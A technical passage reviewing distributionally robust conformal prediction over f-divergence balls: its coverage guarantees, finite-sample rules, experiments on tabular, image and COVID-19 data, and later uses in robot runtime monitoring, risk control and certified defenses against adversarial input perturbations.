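The minimum is exact for total variation but slightly larger than necessary for the smooth divergences, because of the slack in Jensen's inequality. For the chi-squared ball of radius 0.05, averaging g directly gives average worst-case coverage of 90.3% for the largest of 18 scores and 89.9% for the largest of 17. Few users will care about one extra case, and the simple rule needs no integration.

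### When the true divergence exceeds the radius

In Theorem 1, the assumed radius ρ enters only through the level β, and the true divergence ρ* enters only through g. The theorem therefore also gives a guarantee when the user has underestimated the shift.

Suppose a user with 1,000 calibration cases chose a chi-squared radius of 0.05, and therefore the 951st score, but the true divergence is 0.1. Coverage is then at least g₀.₁(951/1,001), which is 88.1%. The table gives this bound for other divergences and compares it with ordinary conformal prediction, which uses the 901st score.

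| True chi-squared divergence | Lowest coverage, radius 0.05 | Lowest coverage, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.2 | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 79.6% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 60.0% |

Cauchois and colleagues describe this decline as graceful, which is fair for the chi-squared ball. The lost coverage grows with the square root of the divergence, so it does not jump when the divergence passes the assumed radius. Assuming too small a radius loses more coverage with the other two balls. If the assumed radius is 0.05 and the true divergence is 0.1, the lower bound on coverage is 86.5% for Kullback–Leibler and 85.0% for total variation.

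The theorem gives no guarantee if the true divergence is infinite, which can happen after a very small change. Suppose one new score in a thousand lies where P₀ has no probability, and the others still follow P₀. The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences are then infinite, although coverage has fallen by at most 0.1 percentage points. In such cases these divergences measure the harm poorly, and total variation would be a better choice.

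These results also assume that ρ is fixed in advance. Ai and Ren prove a version for an estimated radius, in a setting where ρ limits only the shift in the outcome given the input and weighting corrects for changes in the inputs. For a coercive generator, coverage is at least 1−α, minus a term for errors in the weights, if the estimate is at least the true divergence and comes from data independent of the calibration and test cases. An estimate computed from the calibration scores is not independent of the calibration data, so it needs its own analysis.

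### Coverage for one calibration set

All the guarantees above except Proposition 2 are averages over calibration sets, but most users calibrate once and apply the same threshold to many new cases.

As in ordinary conformal prediction, F₀ at the k-th smallest of n independent, continuous scores follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this distribution is a lower bound if scores can tie. For the 951st of 1,000 scores, the parameters are 951 and 50. The share of P₀ below the threshold therefore has a mean of 95.0% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

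Proposition 2 converts this share into worst-case coverage. For the chi-squared ball of radius 0.05, the slope of g near 0.95 is about 1.5, so worst-case coverage varies more than the share does, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. It is below 88.4% for 5% of calibration sets and above 91.7% for another 5%. For about 43% of calibration sets, some distribution in the ball gives the threshold less than the target coverage of 90%.

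Vovk studied this problem for unshifted data in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). The remedy is to require the target coverage for all but a small share δ of calibration sets, which Long and colleagues call a two-level guarantee. This guarantee extends to an f-divergence ball because Proposition 2 implies that coverage is at least 1−α for every distribution in the ball whenever F₀(q̂) is at least β. The user therefore needs a rank k for which F₀(q̂) is below β with probability at most δ.

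The k-th smallest score lies below the β-quantile of P₀ exactly when at least k of the n scores do. The number of scores below that quantile has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability β. So the rule is to take the smallest k with

P(Binomial(n, β) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

For n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the chi-squared ball of radius 0.05, this gives k = 961, ten ranks above the 951 that suffices on average.

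Long and colleagues compare this exact condition with two simpler formulas, which bound the binomial probability using Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities. Hoeffding's adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the level, which is 0.039 in the example and leads to the 989th score. Bernstein's leads to the 974th. The exact rule takes only a short computer search, so there is little reason to use the others. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) traces the Hoeffding version to Vovk and notes that no comparable finite-sample results existed for distribution-free methods other than split conformal prediction.

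The two-level guarantee also needs more data to give a finite threshold. The largest score is high enough only if βⁿ ≤ δ, so n must be at least ln(1/δ)/ln(1/β). The table gives the minimum n for α = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

| Ball | Minimum n, coverage on average | Minimum n, coverage for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 9 | 29 |
| Chi-squared | 19 | 58 |
| Total variation | 19 | 59 |
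| Kullback–Leibler | 31 | 95 |

With the Hoeffding formula, the total variation minimum would be 639 instead of 59, and with the Bernstein formula it would be 343.

Long and colleagues also prove that a two-level guarantee implies average coverage of at least (1−δ)(1−α), which is 85.5% in the example. This general bound is loose here because the 961st score is above the 951st, so it also meets the 90% average guarantee.

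Long and colleagues explain that the ten extra ranks barely change the threshold if the scores are dense near it, but can raise it sharply if the distribution has a heavy tail, because the largest scores lie far apart. Their alternative adds a fixed margin to the threshold itself, which stays finite for any n. To certify that margin, however, the user must know a positive lower bound on the density of the scores, which is rarely available.

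### Exchangeable or independent data

In their abstract, Cauchois and colleagues claim nearly valid coverage "under only the condition that the training data be exchangeable", but Theorem 1 makes the stronger assumption that the calibration scores are independent draws from P₀ and that the new score is independent of them.

Exchangeable calibration scores alone do not guarantee coverage for a new, independent case. Suppose a faulty logger records the same randomly chosen delivery 19 times. The 19 scores are identical, so they are exchangeable, and each has distribution P₀. The rule can only select this score as its threshold. If the errors are continuous, a new, independent delivery from P₀ has an error at or below the threshold only half the time, so coverage is 50% instead of 90%, even with no distribution shift. This does not contradict the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, which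 requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and this one is not.

The proof uses independence twice. First, it treats the threshold as fixed when computing the coverage of the new score. Second, it bounds the average of F₀(q̂) by introducing one more score from P₀ that is independent of the n calibration scores and exchangeable with them. Such a score exists only if all n+1 scores are independent draws from P₀.

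The argument extends to exchangeable data if the ball is centered on the conditional distribution of the next unshifted score given the calibration scores, instead of on P₀. If the test distribution stays within divergence ρ of this conditional distribution for every calibration set, the average probability that the unshifted score is at or below the threshold is still at least ⌈(n+1)β⌉/(n+1), and Jensen's inequality gives the same guarantee. This covers, for example, calibration cases drawn without replacement from a finite pool. The radius is harder to interpret, because the center of the ball changes with the calibration data.

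## The first experiments on tabular and image data

The theorem guarantees coverage for every shift within the radius, but it does not show how large real shifts are or how close they come to the worst case. To find out, Cauchois and colleagues tested the inflated threshold in 2020 on tabular data with an artificial shift, simulated data and newly collected image test sets. They added two more experiments in a March 2023 revision.

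### Tilted tabular data

The tabular experiment used nine regression data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection for testing learning methods. Cauchois and colleagues split each data set at random into thirds, 50 times. For each split, they fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the first third, calibrated absolute-error intervals with a 95% coverage target on the second, and measured coverage on the last.

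To create a shift, they reweighted the test cases instead of collecting new ones. They found the first principal component v of the test inputs, the direction along which the inputs vary most, and gave a case with input x a weight proportional to

w(x) = exp(a · vᵀ(x − x̄)),

where x̄ is the mean input and the strength a runs from −0.64 to 0.64. Their reason for this choice was that inputs that already vary along v may well shift along it in the future.

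At a = 0.64, a case one unit farther along v gets 1.9 times the weight. The same a can be a negligible shift in one data set and a severe one in another, because the size of the shift depends on the spread of the data. If positions along v are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilt moves their mean by aσ standard deviations, and its chi-squared divergence is e^(a²σ²) − 1.

The tilt is a pure covariate shift, so coverage can fall only if the errors are larger for some inputs than for others. The standard intervals still often covered less than 95% of cases, sometimes far less, even under weak tilts.

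Cauchois and colleagues then applied the chi-squared correction with a fixed radius of 0.01. For a 95% target, this raises the quantile level to 0.968, which lowers the permitted miss rate from 5% to 3.2%. Coverage stays at or above 95% as long as the shift makes errors beyond the new threshold at most 1.55 times as common.

On five of the nine data sets, the corrected intervals had average coverage consistently above 95%, where the standard ones had fallen short. Coverage also held on a sixth, ailerons, but still fell short on the banking, Boston housing and California housing data. The Kullback–Leibler correction gave similar results.

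For the five successes, Cauchois and colleagues report the median chi-squared divergence over the tilts. All five medians exceed the radius of 0.01. The last column of the table gives the coverage that the theorem still guarantees at these divergences, leaving out the small finite-sample term.

| Data set | Median divergence | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.03 | 93.7% |
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 | 94.3% |
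| Kinematics | 0.04 | 93.2% |
| Puma | 0.05 | 92.8% |
| Airfoil | 3.65 | 63.0% |

Coverage stayed above 95% because the tilts were less harmful than the worst case, not because the theorem guaranteed it. The reported divergences are for whole cases, and the scores may have shifted much less. A tilt along v also raises the probability of certain inputs whether the model predicts them well or badly, rather than targeting scores above the threshold.

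Cauchois and colleagues attribute the failures on the remaining data sets to divergences about twice as large. Size alone cannot explain the failures, because coverage held on the airfoil data, which had by far the largest divergence of the five. The direction of the tilt must matter too, since a small shift toward inputs with large errors can reduce coverage more than a large shift elsewhere.

The choice of radius is also puzzling. Cauchois and colleagues describe 0.01 as roughly the median divergence over all nine data sets and all tilts, but if the median in every data set is at least 0.02, the overall median must be too. The factor of two between the two common definitions of chi-squared divergence could explain only part of the gap. The experiment therefore mostly tested the threshold on shifts larger than the radius.

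### Sensitivity to a single input

The revision includes an experiment that estimates which inputs make coverage fragile. It used a linear regression model, a 90% coverage target, and UCI data on real estate, weather and wine quality. For each input variable, Cauchois and colleagues estimated the highest miss rate that could result if only that variable's distribution shifted, with the likelihood ratio capped at e^ρ.

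They compared this estimate with the miss rate on the share e^(−ρ) of test cases that had the highest or lowest values of the variable. Keeping the top half, for example, doubles the probability of each remaining case, so it corresponds to a cap of 2. Over 25 random splits, the measured miss rates stayed below the estimated maximum on all three data sets. This is a weak test, because an estimate that is much too high would also pass.

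Coverage was most sensitive to the age of the house in the real estate data and to air pressure in the weather data. In the wine data it was about equally sensitive to every variable.

### Setting the radius from the calibration data

For the simulated and image data, Cauchois and colleagues estimated the radius instead of fixing it. They cut the input space at right angles to some direction and found the lowest threshold that reached the target coverage in every resulting region with at least a share δ of the calibration cases. They did this either for many random directions or for one direction along which the scores tended to rise. They then chose the radius whose inflated level gives that threshold.

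This procedure finds the threshold first and the radius afterward. Cauchois and colleagues prove that if all scores differ, converting the threshold to a radius and back returns the same prediction sets, so the choice of divergence has no effect on coverage in these experiments. The radius only describes which other shifts the threshold protects against.

Restricting the data to a region that holds a share δ of the cases also caps the likelihood ratio at 1/δ, so the threshold never needs to exceed the 1−αδ quantile of the scores. With δ = 1/3 and a 95% target, this is the 98.3% quantile, which corresponds to a chi-squared radius of about 0.068. The procedure therefore cannot protect against a future shift much worse than the differences between regions of the calibration data.

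### A simulation with an increasingly wrong score

In the simulation, the outcome was a linear function of ten inputs plus noise, with coefficients θ₀. The inputs and the noise were all standard normal. The score was the squared error of a linear prediction with coefficients

θ_t = √(1−t²) θ₀ + t θ₁,

where θ₁ is perpendicular to θ₀ and both have length 1. At t = 0 the prediction is as good as possible, and at t = 1 it is unrelated to the outcome. The test data differed from the calibration data only in the mean of the first input, which moved from 0 to 2. Cauchois and colleagues drew 5,000 cases for each, set the radius using 5,000 random directions with δ = 1/3, and averaged over 20 runs.

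The chi-squared divergence between the old and new cases is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, for every t, but the shift in the scores depends on t. At t = 0 the prediction error is pure noise, so moving the inputs does not affect it. There, standard intervals covered 95% of cases, and the robust intervals were only slightly wider. As t grows, the error also contains the term xᵀ(θ₀ − θ_t), which can move with the first input. The standard intervals' coverage fell sharply, while the robust intervals maintained the target coverage over a fairly wide range of t.

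Cauchois and colleagues also report that standard intervals covered less than robust intervals of the same width. This difference comes from comparing the methods at different values of t. At any one t, both methods center their intervals on the same prediction, and each method gives all its intervals the same width, so equal widths mean equal coverage. A standard interval is as wide as a robust one only at a larger t, where the model is worse. The robust method therefore gains its coverage entirely by widening the intervals, and its intervals are not more efficient.

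### New test sets for old image benchmarks

The image experiments used distribution shifts that nobody had deliberately introduced. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain labeled photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Researchers had compared classifiers on all three for years, and some worried that the classifiers had become fitted to the test images. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar therefore built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Published models still lost between 3% and 15% of accuracy on the new CIFAR images and more than 11% on the new ImageNet images.

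Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on 70% of each original data set and calibrated on the other 30%. Each label's score was −log of the probability the network gave it. They tested on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.1, 10,000 from ImageNetV2 and 50,000 digits from QMNIST, an extension of MNIST, and repeated everything over 20 random splits.

Although the new images closely resembled the old ones, the standard sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The miss rate at least doubled on both datasets.

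The inflated thresholds raised coverage on all three test sets. Cauchois and colleagues compared three ways of choosing directions: random sampling, a regression of the scores on the inputs, and a classifier that separated the higher half of the scores from the lower half. Random sampling most consistently reached the target coverage without overshooting it.

The prediction sets did not become much larger, which Cauchois and colleagues found somewhat surprising for ImageNet because it has many classes. The score helps explain this. A set contains every label with probability at least e^(−q), where q is the threshold, so raising q adds only labels whose probabilities lie between the new cut-off and the old one. Many images may have no such label.

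Cauchois and colleagues point out that they could not compute the exact size of these shifts. The lost coverage gives a lower bound, because the divergence between the old and new scores is at least the two-outcome divergence h between the old and new coverage rates. The bound is 0.07²/(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.10, for CIFAR-10 and 0.1²/(0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.11, for ImageNet. Both are at least ten times the radius of 0.01 from the tabular experiment. Keeping the original coverage over a chi-squared ball just large enough to allow these losses requires a level of 98.7% for CIFAR-10 and 96.3% for ImageNet.

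The theorem does not guarantee the image results, because the radius was estimated from the calibration data and it is unknown whether the true divergence was below it. The experiments test the estimated radius and the inflated level together, and the resulting thresholds were high enough for these particular shifts. The procedure searches for inputs that are already hard in the old data, and Cauchois and colleagues consider it unlikely that the new test sets differ from the old ones in this way. All three ways of choosing directions improved coverage, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the procedure would account for other shifts.

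### Weekly forecasts of COVID-19

The other experiment in the revision uses data that change over time. Cauchois and colleagues predicted the share of positive COVID-19 tests one week ahead in 3,140 United States counties, over 34 weeks from January to early August 2021. The inputs were recent averages of reported cases, doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms and responses to a Facebook symptom survey. In each block of three weeks, they fitted a simple logistic model on the first week, calibrated on the second and tested on the third, with a 90% coverage target.

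They used a Kullback–Leibler ball and estimated its radius by comparing the first two weeks of each block. One version used the regression method from the image experiments. The other estimated the divergence directly, with a general-purpose estimator by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, and computed the inflated level from it. This was the paper's only test of the formula with a directly estimated divergence. It assumes that the change from the second week to the third is about as large as the change from the first to the second.

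Standard intervals again covered too little, and both robust versions kept the target coverage. Cauchois and colleagues also tried simply running ordinary conformal prediction with α/2 in place of α. This gives the same level, 95%, as a total variation ball of radius 0.05, and it needs no estimate of the shift. Its coverage was roughly right, and its intervals were only slightly longer than those of most other methods. The researchers judged that the direct estimate of the divergence gave the best balance of coverage and length, but the small difference suggests that most of the benefit came from raising the threshold at all.

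They also looked at April 16, 2021, when cases in Michigan had suddenly risen. The robust intervals generally contained the true values there, as they did in the rest of the country. But counties in the same week share the same wave of infections, so their scores violate the theorem's independence assumption. The 3,140 counties therefore provide much less information about the next week than 3,140 independent cases would.

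## Uses in verification, planning and risk control, 2023 to 2026

In the 2020 paper, the researchers estimated a divergence and put it into the formula only for the COVID-19 forecasts. Robotics researchers made this their usual method. Others extended the idea to losses other than miscoverage and to attacks on individual inputs.

### Monitoring a system while it runs

Engineers often test a controller in a simulator, but the real machine behaves somewhat differently. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) built monitors that predict whether a running system will meet a requirement. The requirement is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities over time, such as "the aircraft stays at or above 60 feet from time 0 to time 105". Each run also has a robustness value,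 which is positive if the run meets the requirement and grows with the margin. In this example it is the lowest height over that period minus 60.

Partway through a run, a learned model predicts the rest of the trajectory, and the monitor computes the robustness of the predicted run. The nonconformity score is the predicted robustness minus the true one, so a large score means the prediction was too optimistic. The threshold q is the quantile of the scores from simulated runs, taken at the inflated level. With probability at least 1−α, the true robustness is at least the predicted robustness minus q. For example, if the predicted lowest height is 75 feet, the limit is 60 feet and q is 8 feet, the lower bound on robustness is 7 feet.

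This probability is an average over all runs. At a target of 80%, at most 20% of all runs can receive a positive bound and then violate the requirement. If the monitor gives a positive bound to only 40% of runs, up to half of those runs could still violate the requirement.

Zhao and colleagues used a total variation ball, so for 80% coverage the inflated level is 0.8 plus the radius. In their first example, they took one simulated trajectory of an F-16 and added independent normal noise to the height at each step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. They calibrated on 2,000 runs, tested on 100 and repeated this 50 times. With a radius of 0.142, the adjusted threshold reached 80% coverage, but the unadjusted one did not.

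They obtained the radius by computing the scores of 1,000 runs from each distribution, fitting a smooth density to each set and integrating half the absolute difference. Their theory instead assumes a limit on the divergence between whole trajectories, but using that divergence here would have made the threshold infinite. The small differences in noise add up over 106 time steps, so the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is about 0.74, far above the permitted failure rate of 0.2. The method succeeded because the scores had shifted much less than the trajectories.

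The second test used a simulated Franka robot arm that picks up a box, presents it to a human inspector at moderate speed and puts it down at a target. In the calibration runs the box started at a random point in a square 20 centimeters wide, and for the test runs the researchers moved the square 1 centimeter along both axes. Nearly 10% of the new starting points lie outside the old square, which makes the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences between trajectories infinite. The total variation distance is just under 0.1 if the arm behaves the same way from the same starting point. The estimated distances between scores, 0.051 and 0.076, are smaller, as the data processing inequality requires.

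*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* extends the same group's method to drone swarms. Its requirements also cover communication. For example, one drone must avoid 14 obstacles, reach its goal and always stay in contact with a ground observer, directly or through another drone. The calibration swarm flew at a reference speed of 6 and the test swarm at 5.9.

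The table lists the radii from both papers. The last two columns follow from the corrected-rank formula with a target of 80%.

| System | Calibration runs | Radius | Rank without adjustment | Rank with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 2,000 | 0.142 | 1,601 | 1,885 |
| Robot arm, robustness score | 1,500 | 0.051 | 1,201 | 1,278 |
| Robot arm, interpretable scores | 1,500 | 0.076 | 1,201 | 1,315 |
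| One drone in a swarm of 5 | 500 | 0.172 | 401 | 487 |
| Swarm of 5 | 500 | 0.140 | 401 | 471 |
| Swarm of 7 | 500 | 0.077 | 401 | 440 |
| Swarm of 10 | 500 | 0.145 | 401 | 474 |

In the single-drone test, a slowdown of less than 2% thus used up most of the 0.2 available. Over 50 repetitions of that test, the adjusted monitor's coverage centered above 80%. In the swarm of five drones, the unadjusted monitor's coverage was too low.

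Another experiment compared three prediction models in the swarm of five, with a 70% target and a radius of 0.217. In a single run with 100 test trajectories, coverage was 78% for a recurrent network, 69% for a convolutional network and 87% for a transformer. The inflated level is 91.7%, so the convolutional network's monitor lost about 23 points, roughly the full amount the radius allows. The sampling error is about 5 points, but the result suggests that an ordinary change of speed can come close to the worst case. The transformer had the highest coverage, but also the least accurate predictions and the loosest bounds.

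Both papers include interpretable monitors because an operator cannot see from a bound on robustness what will go wrong. These monitors bound every future position or every elementary condition in the requirement. An earlier version without shift divided the permitted failure rate α among the H future steps. Under a total variation shift, this would have required a radius below α/H. The robot arm's interpretable monitor looked 13 steps ahead, so the limit would have been 0.015, well below the estimated shift of 0.076. Zhao and colleagues instead use one score, the largest normalized error over all steps, which keeps the full 0.2 available. The resulting monitors are cautious: they reached 80% coverage in the F-16 example even without the adjustment for shift, and they covered all 100 test runs in the comparison of prediction models.

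In both papers, the researchers estimated the radius from test runs to check the guarantee. They had these runs because the deployment was simulated. For practical use, they suggest treating the radius as a tuning parameter. Anyone with several hundred real deployment runs could calibrate on those directly, without a radius.

### Planning with synthetic calibration data

With a fixed calibration set, the radius has to cover the whole change in the environment. In *When Environments Shift*, Deshmukh and Lindemann, two members of the group, and their coauthors Rahaman and Hota describe a way to reduce the radius. They consider a robot that must plan a path among vehicles or pedestrians it does not control, and they assume that some measurable quantity, such as traffic density, largely determines how the others behave.

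The researchers train a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, to produce prediction errors for any value of this quantity. The robot measures the current value, generates a few hundred errors for it and uses them as calibration scores. P₀ is now the distribution of the generated scores, so the radius covers only the difference between that distribution and the distribution of real scores. The planner keeps a safe distance from every position in the prediction regions. If it finds a feasible plan at every step, the whole trip is safe with probability at least 1−α.

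If the gap is measured by an f-divergence, the inflated level applies as before. The generator can supply as many scores as the finite-sample rule requires. But more samples would not help if the generator gets the frequency of large errors wrong.

The experiments used the ∞-Wasserstein distance, not an f-divergence. This distance is the farthest any score must move when one distribution is optimally rearranged into the other. If it is at most r, the scores can be paired so that no pair differs by more than r. The user therefore keeps the 90% level and adds r to the threshold. The results show whether the gap between generator and reality needs covering, but they do not test the inflated level.

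The simulated vehicle drove through a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. In ten test environments, the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the calibration data and headed for progressively different goals. The researchers trained the generator on five of the environments and compared four planners on all ten.

- The first calibrated on the original data with no margin. It often violated the safety requirement when it planned once and then followed the plan.
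- The second used synthetic scores with no margin, and also had violations.
- The third added a margin estimated from test data.
- The fourth added a margin from a theoretical bound on the generator's error.

Both planners with a margin had near-perfect safety and kept 90% coverage in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even for planners whose coverage had dropped, so collision counts alone would not have revealed that the prediction regions had failed.

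The theoretical bound limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square movement, which can be small even if a few scores move a long way. The bound therefore does not by itself justify adding the same number to the threshold. The computation may also be too slow. Generating 500 to 1,000 scores kept it under half a second per planning step, but the simulated vehicle updated its controls every eighth of a second.

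*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the radius of a divergence ball, the reverse of using a ball to inflate a conformal quantile. Its planner protects against every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around the predicted internal state of a learned simulator. The method uses the divergence of each calibration case as a nonconformity score and sets the radius to a conformal quantile of these scores, so the radius is measured rather than assumed. The ball contains the distribution for a new case with a chosen probability, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The guarantee therefore does not extend to an unseen shift.

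### Losses with more than two values

Coverage counts every miss equally, but for some tasks a graded loss is more useful, such as the share of a tumor's pixels that an automatic outline misses. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the conformal guarantee to the expected value of any bounded loss that shrinks as the prediction sets grow. The user adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss to the calibration cases, then picks the smallest sets whose average loss is at most α.

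Under a distribution shift, the worst-case average of a graded loss depends on more than its original average. Suppose one loss equals 1 in 10% of cases, another equals 0.2 in half of cases, and both are 0 otherwise. Both average 0.1. Over a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, the worst-case average is the original average plus √(ρ × variance), as long as the worst-case likelihood ratio stays positive. For ρ = 0.05 this gives 0.167 for the first loss and 0.122 for the second, so no single adjusted level is exact for both.

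The level α′ is still safe for every loss between 0 and 1. Suppose a coin is flipped for each case and lands on "miss" with probability ℓ, the loss for that case. Under any distribution, the probability of a miss then equals the average loss. Flipping the same coins under P and P₀ leaves their divergence unchanged, so the bound for events applies. If the average calibration loss is at most α′, the average loss is therefore at most α for every distribution in the ball. The rule is conservative because it allows for a worst case of 0.167 for both losses in the example.

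Users who want the exact answer compute the worst-case average loss at candidate set sizes, using the dual for general losses from robust optimization, and take the smallest size at which this loss is at most α. They can find that size by bisection because the worst-case loss never increases with set size, but they must repeat the calculation for every model, loss and data set. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) formulates the worst-case calculation for bounded losses over an f-divergence ball. It also requires the likelihood ratio to follow a known ordering of the cases, which rules out erratic shifts and lowers the worst-case loss.

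Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025) take this route in *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, using a 2-Wasserstein ball centered on the empirical distribution of the n calibration cases. A Kullback–Leibler ball with this center would contain only reweighted versions of those cases, so it could never contain a continuous true distribution. The 2020 theorem avoids this problem by centering the ball on P₀ and correcting for sampling error separately. In the Wasserstein approach, one radius has to cover both the sampling error and the shift.

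Iutzeler and Mazoyer tested the method on simulated regression data with five inputs, 250 calibration cases and 100 repetitions. They aimed for 90% coverage in at least 95% of calibration sets. To create a shift, they added noise to the inputs, which moved the data by a Wasserstein distance of 0.612. By their rule of thumb, sampling error required a further 0.894, for a total radius of 1.506. The results fit this estimate:

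- A radius of 0.5 gave too little coverage even without the shift.
- A radius of 1 was enough without the shift but too small with it.
- A radius of 2 was enough in both cases.

The rule of thumb is an empirical choice, because the radius in the theorem contains unknown constants and shrinks very slowly with n when there are many inputs. All the tests used the ordinary miss indicator, so they support the method for coverage but provide little evidence about graded losses.

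Total variation allows a simpler correction. If a loss lies between 0 and B, moving a share ρ of the probability raises its average by at most Bρ, so calibrating to α − Bρ keeps the average loss at or below α after the shift. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a related bound for the unadjusted method, but its penalty is B times the sum of the distances between the new case and each calibration case. With 1,000 calibration cases from one distribution and a shift of 0.001, this sum is already 1, so the penalty equals the largest possible loss and the bound is uninformative.

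Weighting by a known likelihood ratio is the alternative to a ball for coverage, and it also works for graded losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) multiplies each calibration loss by its ratio, so that the weighted average estimates the loss on the new distribution. The ratio must be bounded above, and the estimate becomes less certain as the bound grows.

### Worst-case coverage under adversarial attack

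Research on adversarial attacks has led to a very similar adjustment. An attacker changes a single input, for example by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice, to make the prediction set miss the true label. The usual threat model limits this change to a distance r. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) defend against such attacks by adding random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every calibration and test input before scoring it.

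The noise turns the attack into a shift between distributions. Without an attack, the noisy input follows a normal distribution centered on the original input, and the attack moves its center by at most r. Let β be the probability, over the noise, that the prediction set contains the true label for the original input. By a standard result on randomized smoothing, called a certificate, the probability after the attack is at least

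c(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The function c has the same role as g, but the possible shifts are now movements of a normal distribution instead of an f-divergence ball.

The rest of the argument also matches the 2020 proof. The probability β varies from input to input, but its average is at least the nominal coverage. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that c is convex and increasing, so by Jensen's inequality the average coverage under attack is at least c of the nominal coverage. To guarantee 1−α, the user raises the nominal level to

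1−α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) + r/σ).

For a 90% target and σ = 0.5, this is 96.3% for r = 0.25 and 98.9% for r = 0.5.

The f-divergence formulas would also give valid levels here. At r/σ = 0.5, the attack creates a chi-squared divergence of 0.284 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.125. The corresponding balls require levels of 97.8% and 98.8%, compared with 96.3% from the certificate. The balls are more conservative because they include many shifts that no attacker could produce. The smoothing method also avoids estimating a divergence, the hardest step in the robotics work, because the designer chooses σ and the threat model fixes r.

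Earlier smoothing methods bounded each score separately, which required many noisy copies of every input. Zargarbashi and colleagues need only one. On ImageNet, their prediction sets were about as large as those of the best earlier method with 64 to 128 copies. Processing 5,000 images with a large model took under 3 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours for the earlier method with 128 copies.

They also apply the idea to graded losses between 0 and 1, where their certificate has the same formula as for a miss, which agrees with the coin argument above. They tested it on street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, where the method marks the pixels that may belong to a car and the loss is the share of car pixels it leaves out. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06, the formula lowers the 15% target to about 10.1%. The measured loss fell from 14.0% to 8.3%, and the marked area grew from 8.3% to 11.0% of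 the image, compared with the 5.4% that cars filled.

With only one noisy copy, the size of a prediction set depends more on chance than with many copies. The guarantee also averages over the noise, so an attacker who knew the exact noise in advance could still push coverage below the guaranteed level.

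## Objections to the ball as a model of shift, 2024 to 2026

Like the later work on smoothing with a single noisy copy, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) compares the f-divergence ball with a defense against attacks. It starts with the set of noise distributions that an attack on one input can produce, then enlarges that set to an f-divergence ball so that the 2020 method applies. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this makes the bound looser, though possibly easier to compute. The 2020 level is exact for the ball, so the added looseness comes entirely from enlarging the set. Other researchers have asked whether the ball models ordinary shifts any better.

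### Input shifts that the user can measure

Ai and Ren argue that the 2020 method is far too conservative in practice because it uses a single ball around the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The method therefore protects against the worst way the inputs could have changed, even when the actual change can be measured. For example, a hospital whose patients are getting older can measure the change in their ages before it learns their diagnoses.

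Ai and Ren ran simulations with 50 independent standard normal inputs and an outcome that was a linear function of ten of them plus standard normal noise. Each run had 2,000 training points, half of them used for calibration, and 2,000 test points. To shift the inputs, Ai and Ren raised the mean of one input by η and lowered the mean of another by η, for η = 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8. They also changed the distribution of the outcome given the inputs by making noise larger than 1.86 in absolute value 1.59 times as likely and smaller noise 0.96 times as likely. This conditional shift has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.01. The target coverage was 90%, and results were averaged over 100 runs.

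Ordinary conformal prediction and weighting for the input shift alone both covered too little. The 2020 method covered far more than 90% and often returned infinitely long intervals.

The chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler divergence explains the infinite intervals. The divergence between the old and new cases is the divergence between the inputs plus the average conditional divergence:

KL(cases) = KL(inputs) + average KL(outcome given input).

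Ai and Ren therefore gave the 2020 method a radius equal to ρ plus an estimate of the input divergence. For two normal distributions with identity covariance, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means, which is η² here. The table uses these exact values with ρ = 0.01. The last two columns follow from the Kullback–Leibler relation between the radius and the adjusted risk level α′.

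| Input shift η | Input divergence | Total radius | Adjusted risk level α′ | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.051 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.0030 | 338 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.00006 | about 17,200 |

With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold is finite only if α′ is at least 1/1,001, which limits the radius to 0.367. In the middle case, the exact radius gives a finite threshold equal to the second largest score, but overestimating the input divergence by 0.11 would make the threshold infinite. In the last case, the threshold is finite only if the estimate is at most slightly more than half the true value.

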